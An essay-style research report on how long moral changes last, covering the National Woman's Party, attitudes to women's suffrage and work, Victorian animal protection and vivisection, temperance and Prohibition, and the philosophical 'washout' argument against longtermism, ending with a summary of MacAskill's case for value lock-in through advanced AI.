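| Long membership | Many members had joined during the suffrage campaign and never left | Experienced activists who knew each other |
| Commitment | A few women gave years of work despite isolation and ridicule | Steady lobbying when success was unlikely |
| Exclusiveness | Leaders stopped state branches from recruiting widely | Agreement on one goal, an Equal Rights Amendment |
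| Centralisation | Paul and a small circle decided almost everything | Quick, expert lobbying in Washington |
| Culture | Members met and sometimes lived at the party's headquarters, and called themselves feminists when others avoided the word | A feminist identity and a link to the suffrage campaign |

Some of these features would look like faults in a growing movement. Members complained in 1947 that Paul treated them as inferiors, and the party lost people in two fights over whether to expand. But a small group that agrees on everything may last longer than a large one with some disagreement, as long as the small group isn't trying to win a vote.

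The party's biggest success came in 1964, when Congress was debating a civil rights bill that banned racial discrimination in employment. Party members lobbied for the ban to cover sex as well. Howard Smith, a Virginia congressman who opposed the bill but had long supported the Equal Rights Amendment, proposed the change, and Congress accepted it. The government then did little to enforce the new rule, which was one reason activists founded the National Organization for Women (NOW) in 1966. Four of the ten people who signed NOW's original statement of purpose belonged to the National Woman's Party. In 1967 NOW endorsed the Equal Rights Amendment, which Paul had first drafted in 1923.

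The party also passed on some of its limitations. Its members were mostly white and well off. Women in trade unions opposed their amendment because they feared it would abolish laws protecting female workers. The party also replaced few of the members it lost. *National Woman's Party and the Equal Rights Amendment, 1945-1977* (1994), a thesis on its later years, describes frustrated members turning on one another and dates the party's final collapse to Paul's death in 1977. A suffragist who was 25 in 1920 was 71 when NOW began. A core that doesn't recruit can therefore bridge a gap of about 40 years, but a longer gap, such as the one before the modern revival of animal advocacy, needs new people.

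### Would the movement have revived anyway?

Feminism would probably have revived in the 1960s in some form without Alice Paul. Women's employment and college attendance were rising, and the civil rights movement had shown what protest could achieve. In *The Sequencing of Social Movements*, Minkoff (1997) tested how civil rights protest and the growth of organisations affected feminist protest, and argues that protest spreads between movements partly because the number of campaigning organisations grows, not only because one group's success inspires another. Many of the younger women who started women's liberation groups in the late 1960s had come from civil rights and student politics and owed little to Paul.

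Other organisations kept parts of the cause alive. The League of Women Voters encouraged women to take part in politics, women in trade unions campaigned for equal pay, and a national federation of business and professional women supported the Equal Rights Amendment. Taylor credits the National Woman's Party with helping to bring about President Kennedy's 1961 commission on the status of women. But the commission's main backer, Esther Peterson, opposed the party's Equal Rights Amendment and wanted an alternative, so the party may have helped mostly by putting pressure on its opponents to offer one.

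Feminism revived in Britain, France and West Germany at about the same time, which suggests that a mass movement didn't depend on one American organisation. However, Britain had its own surviving suffrage societies, and activists everywhere could read about events in the United States.

Scholars also usually recognise abeyance in hindsight, after a movement has revived, and rarely study small groups that kept a cause going until the last member died. Kaftan (2020) is an exception. It applies the idea to the Turkish women's movement while the movement was still in decline, and concludes that nobody can predict when that period of abeyance will end. On balance, the National Woman's Party probably did more to influence what the new movement demanded, and to give it a useful law to enforce, than to determine whether the movement would exist.

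### Women voting: from dispute to near-consensus

Before 1920 there were no modern opinion polls, but men voted on women's suffrage in state referendums. About 42 per cent of those voting in New York supported it in 1915, and about 54 per cent did in 1917.

After winning the vote, women took decades to use it as often as men. Allen reports in *Reluctant Suffragettes* that an estimated 65 per cent of women in Chicago did not vote in 1923, ten years after they first gained voting rights. Women's turnout in presidential elections first matched men's in 1980. Southern states kept most Black women from voting until the Voting Rights Act of 1965, so voting took far longer to become an established practice for them.

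Almost all Americans now accept women's suffrage. In YouGov's *Voting Rights* (2025), a poll of 1,102 American citizens, 95 per cent said women should be allowed to vote in national elections and 3 per cent said they should not. The figures for men were nearly the same, at 96 and 1 per cent. Among people under 30, support for women's right to vote was also 95 per cent.

A survey taken a month or two later seems to contradict this. Djupe and Walker (2025), in *The Coming Battle Over Women's Suffrage*, found that 22.6 per cent of about 3,300 adults agreed with repealing the Nineteenth Amendment, including 28 per cent of men and 18 per cent of women. About a fifth agreed that each household should cast a single vote. The gap between the surveys is too large to be sampling error, but the wording might explain it. Djupe and Walker asked people whether they agreed with a statement, and some people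 tend to agree whatever the statement is, while YouGov gave "should" and "should not" as equal options.

Djupe and Walker point out that support for repeal was concentrated among people who believe that God gave men and women different roles, with men as leaders. But they measured that belief by agreement with statements too, so people who tend to agree with any statement would appear to hold both views. YouGov's figure is probably closer to the truth. Still, in an October 2024 survey that Djupe and Walker also report, a quarter of people had recently heard someone argue for repeal. Salon's *MAGA attacks on women voters are no joke* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that repeal has moved from an online joke to a serious proposal on the Christian right.

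### Equality at work and at home

Accepting women as voters did not mean accepting them as colleagues or leaders. In 1936, 16 years after the amendment, only 18 per cent of Americans approved of a married woman working if her husband could support her, according to YouGov's review of old polls. A 1947 poll in Gallup's archive found that 53 per cent approved of having more women as governors, senators, doctors and lawyers. That figure included 7 per cent who thought women should use their talents in the professions but stay out of politics.

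Approval of married women working reached 86 per cent in 1993, but was lower when YouGov asked again recently. Broader measures also stopped rising in the 1990s. In *The End of the Gender Revolution* (2011), Cotter, Hermsen and Vanneman used four questions from the General Social Survey, including whether young children suffer if their mother works and whether men are better suited to politics. According to their later update on the sociology website The Society Pages, the average American gave 1.5 egalitarian answers out of four in 1977 and 2.6 in 1994. The average stayed at about that level until 2008, then rose to 2.8. At the earlier pace, it would have reached 3.5 by 2008.

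Cotter and colleagues found that cohort replacement explained about half of the rise before the stall, but not the stall itself. They suggest that many Americans had come to believe both that women have an equal right to a career and that mothers are naturally better at caring for children. *Separating Spheres* supports this account, as it found that young people's attitudes to equality at work and equality in the family had diverged. Another possible cause is that more men were working very long hours, which made it harder for couples to share housework and childcare. Both explanations fit the timing of the stall, and neither depends much on whether feminists were campaigning.

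In September 2026, YouGov found that more than twice as many Americans wanted the country to go further on gender equality as thought it had gone too far. Gender on the Ballot's *She Votes* (2026), a survey published that October, found that women voters wanted more women in office but thought a woman running for president was held to a higher standard.

### Are young men turning back?

Surveys disagree about this, partly because they cover different countries. King's College London (2026) reported a survey of 29 countries in which 31 per cent of men born between 1997 and 2012 said a wife should always obey her husband, compared with 13 per cent of men born between 1946 and 1964. Among women, 18 per cent of the younger group and 6 per cent of the older group agreed. These figures combine countries as different as India and Britain, so if more of the young respondents lived in countries where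 such views are common, some of the gap between generations would reflect differences between countries.

American polls, by contrast, have found younger people less favourable to traditional gender roles than older people. In a February 2026 poll described in The Argument's *The bros are more liberal than you think*, 48 per cent of people aged 18 to 29 strongly disagreed that society would benefit from a return to traditional gender roles, almost 20 points more than in other age groups. A 2025 poll reported by Giving Compass also found less support for such a return among Gen Z men than among older men.

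The same two polls give conflicting results on what most young men think. In the first, 52 per cent of men under 45 rejected a return to traditional roles, but in the second, 54 per cent of Gen Z men supported one. The age groups differ, and respondents could take "traditional gender roles" to mean anything from a wife obeying her husband to a father fixing the car. In the second poll, Gen Z women were 19 points less supportive than Gen Z men, so the gap between the sexes is large whichever level of male support is right.

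Young people also seem to be dividing by party over gender roles, as with same-sex marriage. Slate's *Gen Z is more progressive than millennials, except in one crucial way* (2026) cites research showing that young Republicans of both sexes are moving towards traditional roles.

### Did having the vote change attitudes?

Switzerland offers unusually good evidence because its cantons (states) gave women the vote at different times. Swiss men rejected women's suffrage in a national referendum in 1959, with 67 per cent against, but three cantons introduced it locally in 1959 and 1960. Others followed, and in 1971 a second referendum extended it to national elections. A woman born in 1935 could first vote at 24 if she lived in Vaud and at 36 if she lived in Bern.

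Slotwinski and Stutzer (2022), in *Women Leaving the Playpen*, compared women of the same age in towns within 3 kilometres of a border between cantons. Decades later, women who were over 35 when they gained the vote were about 10 percentage points less likely to have paid work than women who had been under 17. They were also less likely to have continued their education. In smaller surveys, women who had gained the vote later gave more traditional answers about jobs, childcare and who should earn the family's living.

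The effect on men is a more direct test of whether a practice creates its own support. In 1959, men in border towns that would get suffrage earlier were 3 points more favourable to it than men across the border, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By 1971, after living with women voters, they were 9 points more favourable, so the gap had grown by about 6 points. Experience of suffrage therefore seems to have led some men who had opposed it to support it.

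In a 1981 referendum on equal rights for men and women, however, the two sides of the border voted almost identically. Experience of women voting may have made men more favourable to suffrage but not to equality in general. Or the later towns may have caught up, since by then women in every town had been voting in national elections for ten years. Women also voted in the 1981 referendum, so the result does not reflect men's views alone.

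Evidence from Germany suggests that winning the vote may not achieve much by itself. Bühler and Sabet (2025) found in *Elite Reform and Mass Resistance* that after German women gained the vote, precincts with more elite women supported a party that had long backed women's rights, while those with more non-elite women moved towards nationalist parties that promoted traditional roles. This difference lasted for several elections.

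### Why the vote needs no campaign

Once women vote, each new generation grows up seeing them do it and learns to accept it without needing to hear an argument for it. That acceptance in turn helps keep women's suffrage in place. In the century since the Nineteenth Amendment, the disasters its opponents predicted have not happened. Women are also half the electorate, so a politician who proposes to disenfranchise them risks losing a great many votes. Repealing the amendment would require the approval of two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states.

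No practice comparable to voting supports equality at home. A law can open every polling station to women on the same day, but each time a child is sick, a couple has to decide who will give up time or income to look after them. Children who grow up watching their mothers do most of the housework also learn from that.

People can also accept a reform for reasons that don't apply to the next one. Many suffragists had argued that women would bring a mother's virtues to public life, and Cobble notes that the League of Women Voters continued to present women as above party politics. Someone persuaded by the argument about motherhood could support votes for women and still think a mother's place was at home.

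*Dr. Rebecca DeWolf Discusses Gendered Citizenship* describes a conflict over the Equal Rights Amendment that lasted from the 1920s to the early 1960s and involved politicians, lawyers and officials as well as former suffragists. They disagreed about what equal citizenship required, even though women already had the vote. Congress approved the amendment in 1972, but it was three states short of ratification when the deadline passed in 1982, and many of the campaigners who stopped it were women.

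## Victorian animal protection, vegetarianism and temperance: what faded and what lasted

Unlike women, who can defend their right to vote at every election, animals can't defend the protections people give them. British campaigners won a good deal of protection for animals in the nineteenth century but lost most of their influence in the first half of the twentieth. When a new movement grew up in the 1960s and 1970s, some of the moral changes the Victorians had brought about were still in place.

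### From the street to the laboratory

In 1822 Parliament passed an act that let magistrates fine people for cruelty to horses, cattle and sheep. Richard Martin, the MP behind it, helped found a society in 1824 to enforce the law, and in 1840 Queen Victoria allowed it to become the Royal Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals (RSPCA). One of its inspectors, James Piper, died in 1838 of injuries from trying to stop a cockfight, according to the RSPCA's timeline. By the 1890s, Anderson (2016) reports, the society had 120 inspectors and brought 71,657 prosecutions in a decade, or about 60 a year for each inspector.

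Vegetarians, who formed a national society at Ramsgate in 1847, asked people to change much more. Many joined for their own health, and the society stayed small. *A New Age for a New Century* (Bates, 2017) puts its membership at no more than a few hundred, though other counts from the end of the century are higher.

The most bitter dispute was over vivisection, as people then called experiments on living animals. In 1875 the Irish writer Frances Power Cobbe helped form the Victoria Street Society to campaign against it, and the government set up an inquiry. Hamilton's *On the Cruelty to Animals Act, 15 August 1876* describes the resulting act as the world's first law to regulate animal research. The act required experimenters to have a licence. *An Anglocentric History of Anaesthetics and Analgesics* credits Cobbe with a major part in making anaesthetics a legal requirement. But the act allowed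 exemptions, and senior scientists vouched for the applicants. Critics called it the Vivisector's Charter.

Cobbe wanted to abolish vivisection. In 1898 the society, by then called the National Anti-Vivisection Society, voted by 29 to 23 to seek lesser measures in the meantime. In response, Cobbe founded a rival, the British Union for the Abolition of Vivisection, or BUAV (Bates, 2017, *The Research Defence Society*).

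Henry Salt, a former schoolmaster at Eton, thought all these causes were a single cause. In 1891 he and several friends founded the Humanitarian League, which opposed inflicting avoidable suffering on any sentient being. The League campaigned against hunting, vivisection, flogging and the death penalty. It relied more on books and journals than on a large membership, and its Croydon branch had only 56 members in 1914.

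### The experiments kept increasing

Official figures from Hansard (1978) and Hansard (1976), the record of Parliament's proceedings, and from the Home Office's *Annual Statistics of Scientific Procedures on Living Animals, Great Britain 2025* (2026) show how little the campaign did to reduce animal research:

| Year | Experiments on living animals in Great Britain |
|---|---|
| 1878 | 481 |
| 1900 | 10,839 |
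| 1914 | 87,253 |
| 1938 | 958,761 |
| 1961 | 3,896,581 |
| 1971 | 5,607,435 |
| 2025 | 2.54 million |

The last figure isn't strictly comparable with the others, since nearly half of the procedures in 2025 consisted of breeding genetically altered animals.

The number of animal experiments grew about 180-fold between 1878 and 1914, when the movement was at its height, elevenfold between 1914 and 1938, and less than sixfold between 1938 and 1971. The number is therefore a poor guide to how many people objected to the experiments, and mostly reflected the uses medicine had found for animals. *Vivisection* (1920), a report in a medical journal, states that public health authorities carried out over 24,000 of the roughly 62,700 experiments in 1919, and that another 25,000 tested sera, vaccines and drugs. About 93 per cent of the total took place without anaesthetics. Most of these were probably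 injections rather than surgery, although an injection could give an animal a fatal disease.

### Why the movement lost influence

Bates gives several reasons why the anti-vivisection movement declined around the First World War. Many groups suspended their work when the war began. Others campaigned against compulsory vaccination of soldiers, which led MPs to call them unpatriotic and newspapers to ignore them. After the war people had less money to give, and most of the movement's founders were old or dead. The societies they had founded competed with each other. Doctors said that animal research had saved wounded men, and scientists increasingly had to experiment on animals to earn their colleagues' respect.

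Of these causes, money fits the evidence least well. The Research Defence Society, which physiologists founded in 1908 to protect their work, had an income of less than £750 in 1921, and one of its opponents was spending more than that on stationery.

The loss of leaders does explain the end of the Humanitarian League. Salt ran it for its whole existence, and it closed in December 1919, soon after his wife died. But it can't explain what happened to the BUAV, which presented a petition with more than 400,000 signatures in 1906, two years after Cobbe died.

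That petition supported a bill to ban experiments on dogs, and the bill's history is also evidence against blaming everything on divisions among campaigners. The BUAV backed this limited measure even though it wanted total abolition. MPs introduced versions of the bill repeatedly. In 1913 a committee voted 13 to 12 to allow experiments under anaesthetic, which effectively killed the bill. In 1919 another version passed its main debate, but the government then ordered its MPs to vote it down. The Research Defence Society and the British Medical Association blocked or delayed the other versions with the help of only a few dozen MPs with medical or scientific training.

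Another petition for the dogs, in 1927, had a million signatures, more than twice as many as in 1906. Public sympathy for dogs had survived the war, but the campaigners could no longer turn it into law. Four members of the first Labour cabinet, in 1924, had supported a group that wanted total abolition. None of them acted on it, and one, J. R. Clynes, admitted being unable "to harmonise his public duties with his private opinion".

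The public later seems to have lost interest. When a government committee reviewed the law on animal experiments between 1963 and 1965, it heard so little from the public that it asked newspaper editors what their readers thought. Several developments since 1927 may help explain this. The Nazis had banned vivisection in 1933, and a few leading British campaigners were fascists. During the Second World War, six anti-vivisection societies opposed inoculating troops against diphtheria, and they later lost their charitable status. Medicine had also become far better at curing people. Still, campaigners soon collected 300,000 signatures against the committee's report, so there was still a good deal of untapped sympathy for their cause.

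Germany provides a rough test of whether war or medicine did more to defeat the British campaign against vivisection. It suffered at least as much as Britain in the First World War, but Bates describes a "crisis of medicine" there afterwards, in which many people lost faith in laboratory science and turned to alternative healers. Opposition to vivisection became more popular. One comparison can't settle this, especially since the Nazis promoted the cause for their own reasons. But it suggests that British campaigners lost mainly because the public trusted doctors, and that the war hurt them mostly by strengthening that trust.

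### What survived

The belief that it is wrong to beat a horse in the street survived after working horses had disappeared from the roads. Nobody has seriously proposed to bring back bear-baiting, and the Protection of Animals Act of 1911, which covered almost every kind of cruelty, stayed in force in England and Wales until a stronger law replaced it in 2006. Anderson reports that in 2010 the RSPCA investigated almost 160,000 complaints and got 1,086 people convicted. That is far below the 7,000 prosecutions a year of the 1890s, but many of those involved working animals that were no longer on the roads by 2010.

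The RSPCA may have lasted partly because it avoided demands that would have lost it support. In 1934 the Research Defence Society listed a change in the RSPCA's attitude to research among the Society's main achievements. By the 1950s the RSPCA was again pressing the government for tighter controls on laboratories, though with little success.

The act of 1876 remained in force for 110 years without a single successful prosecution, and in 1954 the government couldn't say whether it had ever refused anyone a licence. The law's survival is a poor measure of moral concern, which rose and fell a great deal between 1876 and 1986.

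Vegetarianism also rose and fell. Twigg (1981), in *The Vegetarian Movement in England, 1847-1981*, finds steady long-term growth with peaks and low points along the way. The peaks came around 1850, in the 1880s and 1890s, to some degree in the 1930s, and again in the 1970s. During one low point, in 1949, the editor of an independent vegetarian journal declared the movement "as dead as the proverbial Dodo", according to *The Order of the Golden Age*, a history of a Christian group that had promoted a meatless diet.

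Yet the Vegan Society, now better known abroad than the Vegetarian Society, began in one of these troughs. Some British vegetarians had argued against eggs and milk since at least 1909, and Faunalytics' *The Road To Veganism In Britain, 1909-1944* traces the debate through decades of the Vegetarian Society's journal. It ended in November 1944 with a split that Wrenn (2019), in *The Vegan Society and social movement professionalization 1944–2017*, calls friendly but drawn-out. A movement in abeyance can evidently develop its ideas as well as preserve them. The Vegetarian Society had only 6,500 members in 2023, according to the online encyclopedia article *Vegetarian Society*, although far more people than that avoided meat.

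### Did the revival inherit anything?

Salt's book *Animals' Rights* (1892) argued that justice, not just kindness, requires people to respect animals' interests. It had little influence on the law in Salt's lifetime, though Salt's other writings helped persuade the young Mohandas Gandhi of the moral case for vegetarianism. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose *Animal Liberation* (1975) was the best-known book of the revival, wrote a preface for a 1980 edition of *Animals' Rights* and said that later writers had added little of importance to Salt's case.

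But Singer stopped eating meat in about 1970, after a fellow student at Oxford explained why he didn't eat it. Singer had not learned that case from Salt or from a vegetarian society. Their circle at Oxford was reacting to factory farming, which barely existed when Salt was writing. They could use Salt's arguments because they had already reached much the same conclusions, so his book looks more like a useful precedent than a cause of their views.

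Ruth Harrison's case is better evidence of inheritance. Her *Animal Machines* (1964) exposed conditions on factory farms and led the British government to set up an inquiry. Harrison grew up in a vegetarian family, and her father, Stephen Winsten, wrote a biography of Salt. However, a leaflet about veal calves from a small campaign group prompted her to investigate. Both her upbringing and the campaign group seem to have mattered.

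Organisations also carried some of the work forward. Two former members of the Humanitarian League founded what became the League Against Cruel Sports in 1924, and it was still campaigning when Parliament banned hunting with dogs in England and Wales eighty years later. The Universities Federation for Animal Welfare commissioned the study that proposed in 1959 that researchers should replace, reduce and refine their use of animals. These principles later shaped the law. A few individuals kept campaigning throughout. Lizzy Lind af Hageby helped to expose experiments at University College London in 1903. In 1957, aged 79, she protested outside the Russian embassy when the Soviet Union sent the dog Laika to die in space.

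The moral argument had changed, though. Many Victorians objected to vivisection mainly because they thought it made people callous. The Animals' Friend Society, a radical group of the time, called it a moral failing that turned people against scientists, encouraged cruelty to humans, drew charity away from human causes and offended God. None of these objections was about the animals. Later campaigners mostly argued from the animals' own interests, as Salt had. Opposition to animal experiments declined and then revived, but if we define the attitude as including animals in the moral circle, much of the Victorian public may never have held it.

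Twigg thinks vegetarianism rises and falls with wider movements in English culture, such as socialism, pacifism and the counterculture, which value nature and feeling over reason and industry. On that view, something like the revival of the 1970s would probably have happened even if every Victorian society had closed. That seems right for the revival as a whole, but the older movement gave it organisations, a few experienced people and ready-made arguments, which probably helped it grow faster.

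### Temperance: a victory that lasted 13 years

The temperance movement was much larger than any of these and won much more. In the United States, the Woman's Christian Temperance Union alone had about 345,000 members in 1921. National Prohibition, which banned making, transporting and selling alcoholic drinks, began in January 1920, a few months before women won the vote. Both reforms were constitutional amendments, but the states repealed Prohibition in December 1933, and it remains the only amendment ever repealed.

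Prohibition reduced drinking at first. *The Creation of the National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism*, a history of the main American agency for alcohol research, cites a commission which found that problem drinking, arrests for drunkenness and deaths from liver cirrhosis all fell substantially in the early years. The commission also concluded that many Americans had found the ban an intolerable restriction on their freedom. *Alcohol as cultural asset*, a German review, explains repeal more by the Depression, when legal alcohol offered the government a new source of tax. The two explanations are compatible, because the need for revenue helps to explain why repeal came in 1933, but taxing alcohol would have been much less tempting if most people had still thought that selling beer was wrong.

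Drinking took decades to recover. By government estimates, American adults drank about 2.6 gallons of pure alcohol a year before the First World War and about 1 gallon in 1934. *Twenty-Five Years of Alcohol Epidemiology* implies a figure of about 2.3 gallons in 1965 and reports a peak of just below 2.8 gallons in 1980 and 1981. If Americans would otherwise have gone on drinking 2.6 gallons, the shortfall shrank from 1.6 gallons in 1934 to 0.3 in 1965, a retention rate of about 0.2. This estimate is very rough, because poverty also kept drinking down in 1934 and sales figures leave out bootleg liquor.

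Support for banning alcohol also faded slowly. About 27 per cent of those who voted on repeal in 1933 wanted to keep Prohibition. In Gallup's polls from the late 1930s, roughly a third of Americans said they would vote to bring it back, and by the late 1970s about a fifth said so. Temperance organisations declined faster. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union reached about 372,000 members in 1931 and had about 217,000 ten years later.

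British temperance campaigners never won a ban on alcohol. A medical journal remarked in *The Effects of Indulgence in Alcohol* (1919) that the "manners and methods" of many teetotallers had brought their cause into contempt, and in 1921 the same journal did not consider prohibition a live issue in Britain. But a more modest measure, the afternoon closing of pubs that the government imposed during the First World War, remained compulsory in England and Wales until 1988.

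American drinking began to fall again in the 1980s. Mothers Against Drunk Driving, which Candace Lightner founded in 1980 after a drunk driver killed her daughter, asked people not to drive after drinking rather than to give up alcohol. It may have succeeded partly because it asked for less. However, consumption fell for many reasons, and the group had little connection with the old temperance movement.

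### Which explanation fits?

Four explanations for why some of these changes lasted and others didn't are the cost to ordinary people, dependence on a few leaders, whether the public could see the victims, and whether later science supported the cause. This is how they apply:

| Cause | Cost to ordinary people | Relied on a few leaders | Visible victims | Later science | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
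| Ending open cruelty | Low | No | Yes | Supportive | Lasted |
| Vegetarianism | High | Partly | Rarely | Mixed | Rose and fell |
| Ending vivisection | Seemed high | Partly | No | Hostile | Lost influence |
| Prohibition | High | No | Yes | Supportive on health | Repealed |

How much people had to give up best explains which causes lasted. Most people could stop beating horses without noticing, but vegetarians had to refuse meat every day, and the public came to believe that ending vivisection would lead to more human deaths. The other three explanations don't easily account for Prohibition, which failed even though the temperance movement had a mass membership, anyone could see what drink did to some families, and later research confirmed that heavy drinking damages the liver.

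Public familiarity with the animals may also matter. The million people who signed the 1927 petition had never seen inside a laboratory, but they knew dogs. Experimenters later relied mainly on rats and mice, which the public regarded as vermin, and people protested less even as the number of animals used rose into the millions. Twigg also argues that town life separates the animals people love from the animals they eat, which would help explain why so much sympathy for pets never extended to animals slaughtered for food.

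Even the explanation based on how much a change requires of people has exceptions. Banning experiments on stray dogs would have required nothing directly of most voters, and few people hunted foxes, but the dog bills failed and hunting remained legal until this century. In both cases a small group with influence in Parliament had a lot to lose. Reformers in these cases also failed to win a change, which may have different causes from failing to keep one.

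Four cases are too few to show which explanation is right. Suppose a trait has nothing to do with whether a moral change lasts, and each cause has it or lacks it on the toss of a coin. The trait will still match all four outcomes one time in 16. Anyone who considers ten such traits has a 48 per cent chance of finding at least one that fits perfectly, and historians have suggested many more than ten. It is also easy to judge that a cause demanded a lot of people once we know it failed. A fairer test would take every cause that people petitioned Parliament about in, say, 1890, have raters score each one without knowing what became of it, and then compare the ratings with the outcomes.

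## The argument that work on values washes out

The movements of the past two centuries are too recent to show how much of a moral change remains after a thousand years. Some philosophers expect almost nothing to remain. They use the term "washout" for the fading of an action's effects until those effects make no noticeable difference. If these philosophers are right, advocates should judge their work by what it achieves in the next few decades.

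### The case for spreading values

Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, made the case for spreading values in 2013 on the website Reducing Suffering. Take an advocate whose values are rare. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that humanity survives and settles space, and that people who share the advocate's values will control 1 per cent of that future's resources. If the advocate sees little worth in what everyone else would do, the expected share of the future that goes well is:

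0.40 × 0.01 = 0.004

Raising the odds of survival by 5 per cent does as much good as raising support for a value by 5 per cent, so an advocate should work on whichever is easier to raise. Tomasik guessed that an organisation with millions of dollars would be lucky to improve the odds of survival by 0.1 per cent, but could plausibly increase support for a rare value by 5 per cent. On those guesses, spreading the value would do 50 times as much good. The advantage disappears as a value becomes common, because 50,000 converts add only 0.1 per cent to a movement of 50 million.

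This calculation depends on the share of supporters in the far future, but a campaign changes the share today. Tomasik admits in a footnote that the share may go back down. If each generation kept 70 per cent of the increase, a 5 per cent increase would shrink to 0.1 per cent in about 330 years, eliminating the fiftyfold advantage.

Anthis and Paez are less worried that the moral circle will shrink. They think it unlikely that groups such as women or children will drop out of it again. They see a greater danger of stagnation, in which the circle keeps growing but never reaches beings as unfamiliar as sentient software. The recent fall in support for same-sex marriage is a reason not to be too confident, though it has undone only a small part of the earlier rise.

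They also hope that concern for one group leads to concern for others, so that a campaign for farmed animals might prepare people to care about artificial minds. In the psychological studies they cite, people who rank humans far above animals also tend to be more prejudiced against other humans. But such correlations don't show that changing one attitude would change the other.

### The reply that it all fades

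The washout argument against this kind of work goes roughly as follows:

1. Work on values is a good way to improve the far future only if we can expect it to make a large difference there.
2. The difference shrinks over time, as people drift back, die or fail to pass the view on, and as other events overtake it.
3. Nothing will stop the shrinking before the difference becomes negligible.
4. A tiny chance that something will stop it should not decide what we do.
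5. Advocates therefore have to justify their work by its effects in the near future.

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, call the central claim the "washing-out hypothesis". They argue that effects on the far future matter most in today's most important decisions, but accept that the hypothesis is true of some other decisions. The hypothesis is about expected effects rather than actual ones. A chance meeting in 1800 may have changed who has been born ever since, but nobody could have predicted whether that would be for the better.

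Effects can wash out of a decision even if they last. *Formalising the "washing out hypothesis"* (Webb, 2021) models an altruist who receives evidence about the value of a short-term project and a long-term one. The evidence gets less reliable the further ahead the altruist looks. A sensible person gives unreliable evidence less weight, so the long-term project may look no better than average even when its true benefits are large.

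Christian Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* models how later events can erase an action's effect. The action makes some good state of the world more likely, but each year there is a chance of an event that determines whether that state holds, regardless of what anyone did before. For a moral attitude, this might be a war or a religious revival. If the chance is 1 per cent a year, 37 per cent of the expected effect remains after a century and about 0.004 per cent after a thousand years.

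The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism* that probabilities compound over a billion years to leave a negligible chance of doing good. Even if each generation passed on 99.9999 per cent of a difference in values, less than one part in 100 trillion would remain after a billion years.

Thorstad argues in *The scope of longtermism* that, for most actions, the probability of a long-term effect falls quickly as the size of the effect grows, which he calls rapid diminution. If an action's possible long-term effects follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation worth ten lives, the chance that it does more good than saving 50 lives is below one in a million, and the chance of an astronomical benefit is too small to matter. Thorstad accepts that searching for dangerous asteroids may be an exception to rapid diminution, but he thinks anyone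 who claims another exception has to show why it is one.

### Adding up a fading effect

A retention rate of 0.7 every 30 years means that a difference shrinks by about 1.2 per cent a year and halves in 58 years. If it starts at *D*₀ and shrinks at a constant rate *λ*, the total over all future years is:

total = *D*₀ / *λ*

For a campaign that starts with a difference of 10 percentage points, the total effect is 10 / 0.0119, or about 840 point-years, the same as a 10-point difference that lasts 84 years and then vanishes. About 70 per cent of the total comes in the first century. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that the far future might begin after 100 years. By that standard, most of this campaign's effect is in the near future, as the washing-out hypothesis predicts.

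The total is larger if the number of beings the attitude affects grows over time. If the number grows by 1 per cent a year, this offsets most of the fading and the total rises to about 5,300. If the number grew faster than the difference shrank, the total would not level off while that growth continued.

Uncertainty about the retention rate also strengthens the advocate's case. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9. The average is still 0.7, but the expected difference after 300 years is 1.7 points, compared with 0.3 if the rate were known to be 0.7. Nearly all of the 1.7 points comes from the 0.9 case, which has a probability of one half, so the argument doesn't rely on tiny probabilities. However, even a rate of 0.9 leaves almost nothing after two thousand years.

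### A small chance of permanence

The sum changes completely if the difference might never fade. Suppose there is a small chance that the full 10 points last for a million years, and that otherwise they fade as before:

| Chance that the difference lasts | Point-years from fading | Point-years from lasting | Share of total from lasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 841 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 841 | 100 | 11% |
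| 1 in 10,000 | 841 | 1,000 | 54% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 840 | 10,000 | 92% |
| 1 in 100 | 833 | 100,000 | 99% |

If the chance that the difference lasts exceeds about 1 in 12,000, that case contributes more than all the others together. The retention rate, which surveys and historical evidence might help us estimate, then hardly matters.

Critics distrust this step because nobody can tell a chance of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 100,000, yet the choice between them decides the answer. A longer future can also offset any reduction in probability. Over a billion years, a chance of 1 in 12 million would be enough. Someone who always reasons this way will give up a large, guaranteed benefit for a tiny chance of a vast one. Philosophers call this fanaticism. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that their case may depend on a controversial assumption about very small probabilities. Tarsney concludes that,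 on some plausible views of the world, the case for long-term work depends on tiny chances of enormous payoffs.

Two other objections would worry even someone willing to act on small probabilities. One is that a campaign can cause a permanent loss as well as a permanent gain. If it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a permanent 10-point gain and a 0.9 in 1,000 chance of provoking a backlash that produces a permanent 10-point loss, the expected gain falls from 10,000 point-years to 1,000.

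The other is Thorstad's rapid diminution. Suppose a 10-point difference has a 1 in 100 chance of lasting 1,000 years, and each tenfold increase in duration makes it a hundred times less likely to last. Lasting 1,000 years then contributes 100 expected point-years, lasting 10,000 contributes 10, and lasting 100,000 contributes 1. If each tenfold increase made it only five times less likely to last, the contributions would double instead. So the advocate needs a reason to think the probability falls more slowly than the duration grows.

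How fast moral differences shrink, and whether anything will stop the shrinking, are empirical questions that nobody can answer well yet. Two people could agree on every number in the table and still disagree about whether a 1 in 12 million chance should decide how a charity spends its money, because that is not an empirical question.

### Lock-in before the effect fades

MacAskill argues that permanence is a realistic possibility. Greaves and MacAskill say it would require two or more states of the world that would each last extremely long, that differ in value, and that we can make more or less likely before the world settles into one. Human extinction is their clearest example. They mention the values that the world converges on as another area to consider, but do not develop it.

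Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by MacAskill, follows an existing definition of lock-in as a moment that greatly reduces uncertainty about how something will turn out in the long run. It argues that constant change in the past does not show that change will continue, since a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles. Values have kept changing partly because people die, cannot fully determine what their successors will believe, and cannot build institutions that reliably carry out their wishes.

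Advanced AI could remove all three limits. A government could have an AI enforce a constitution and check later versions of the AI against a stored copy of the original. Rulers might live indefinitely, biologically or as software, and designers could choose the preferences of new digital beings. Leaders whose power was secure for only ten years could use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40, which MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". He isn't confident that any of this will happen, but expects the variance in the future's value to fall by about a third this century.

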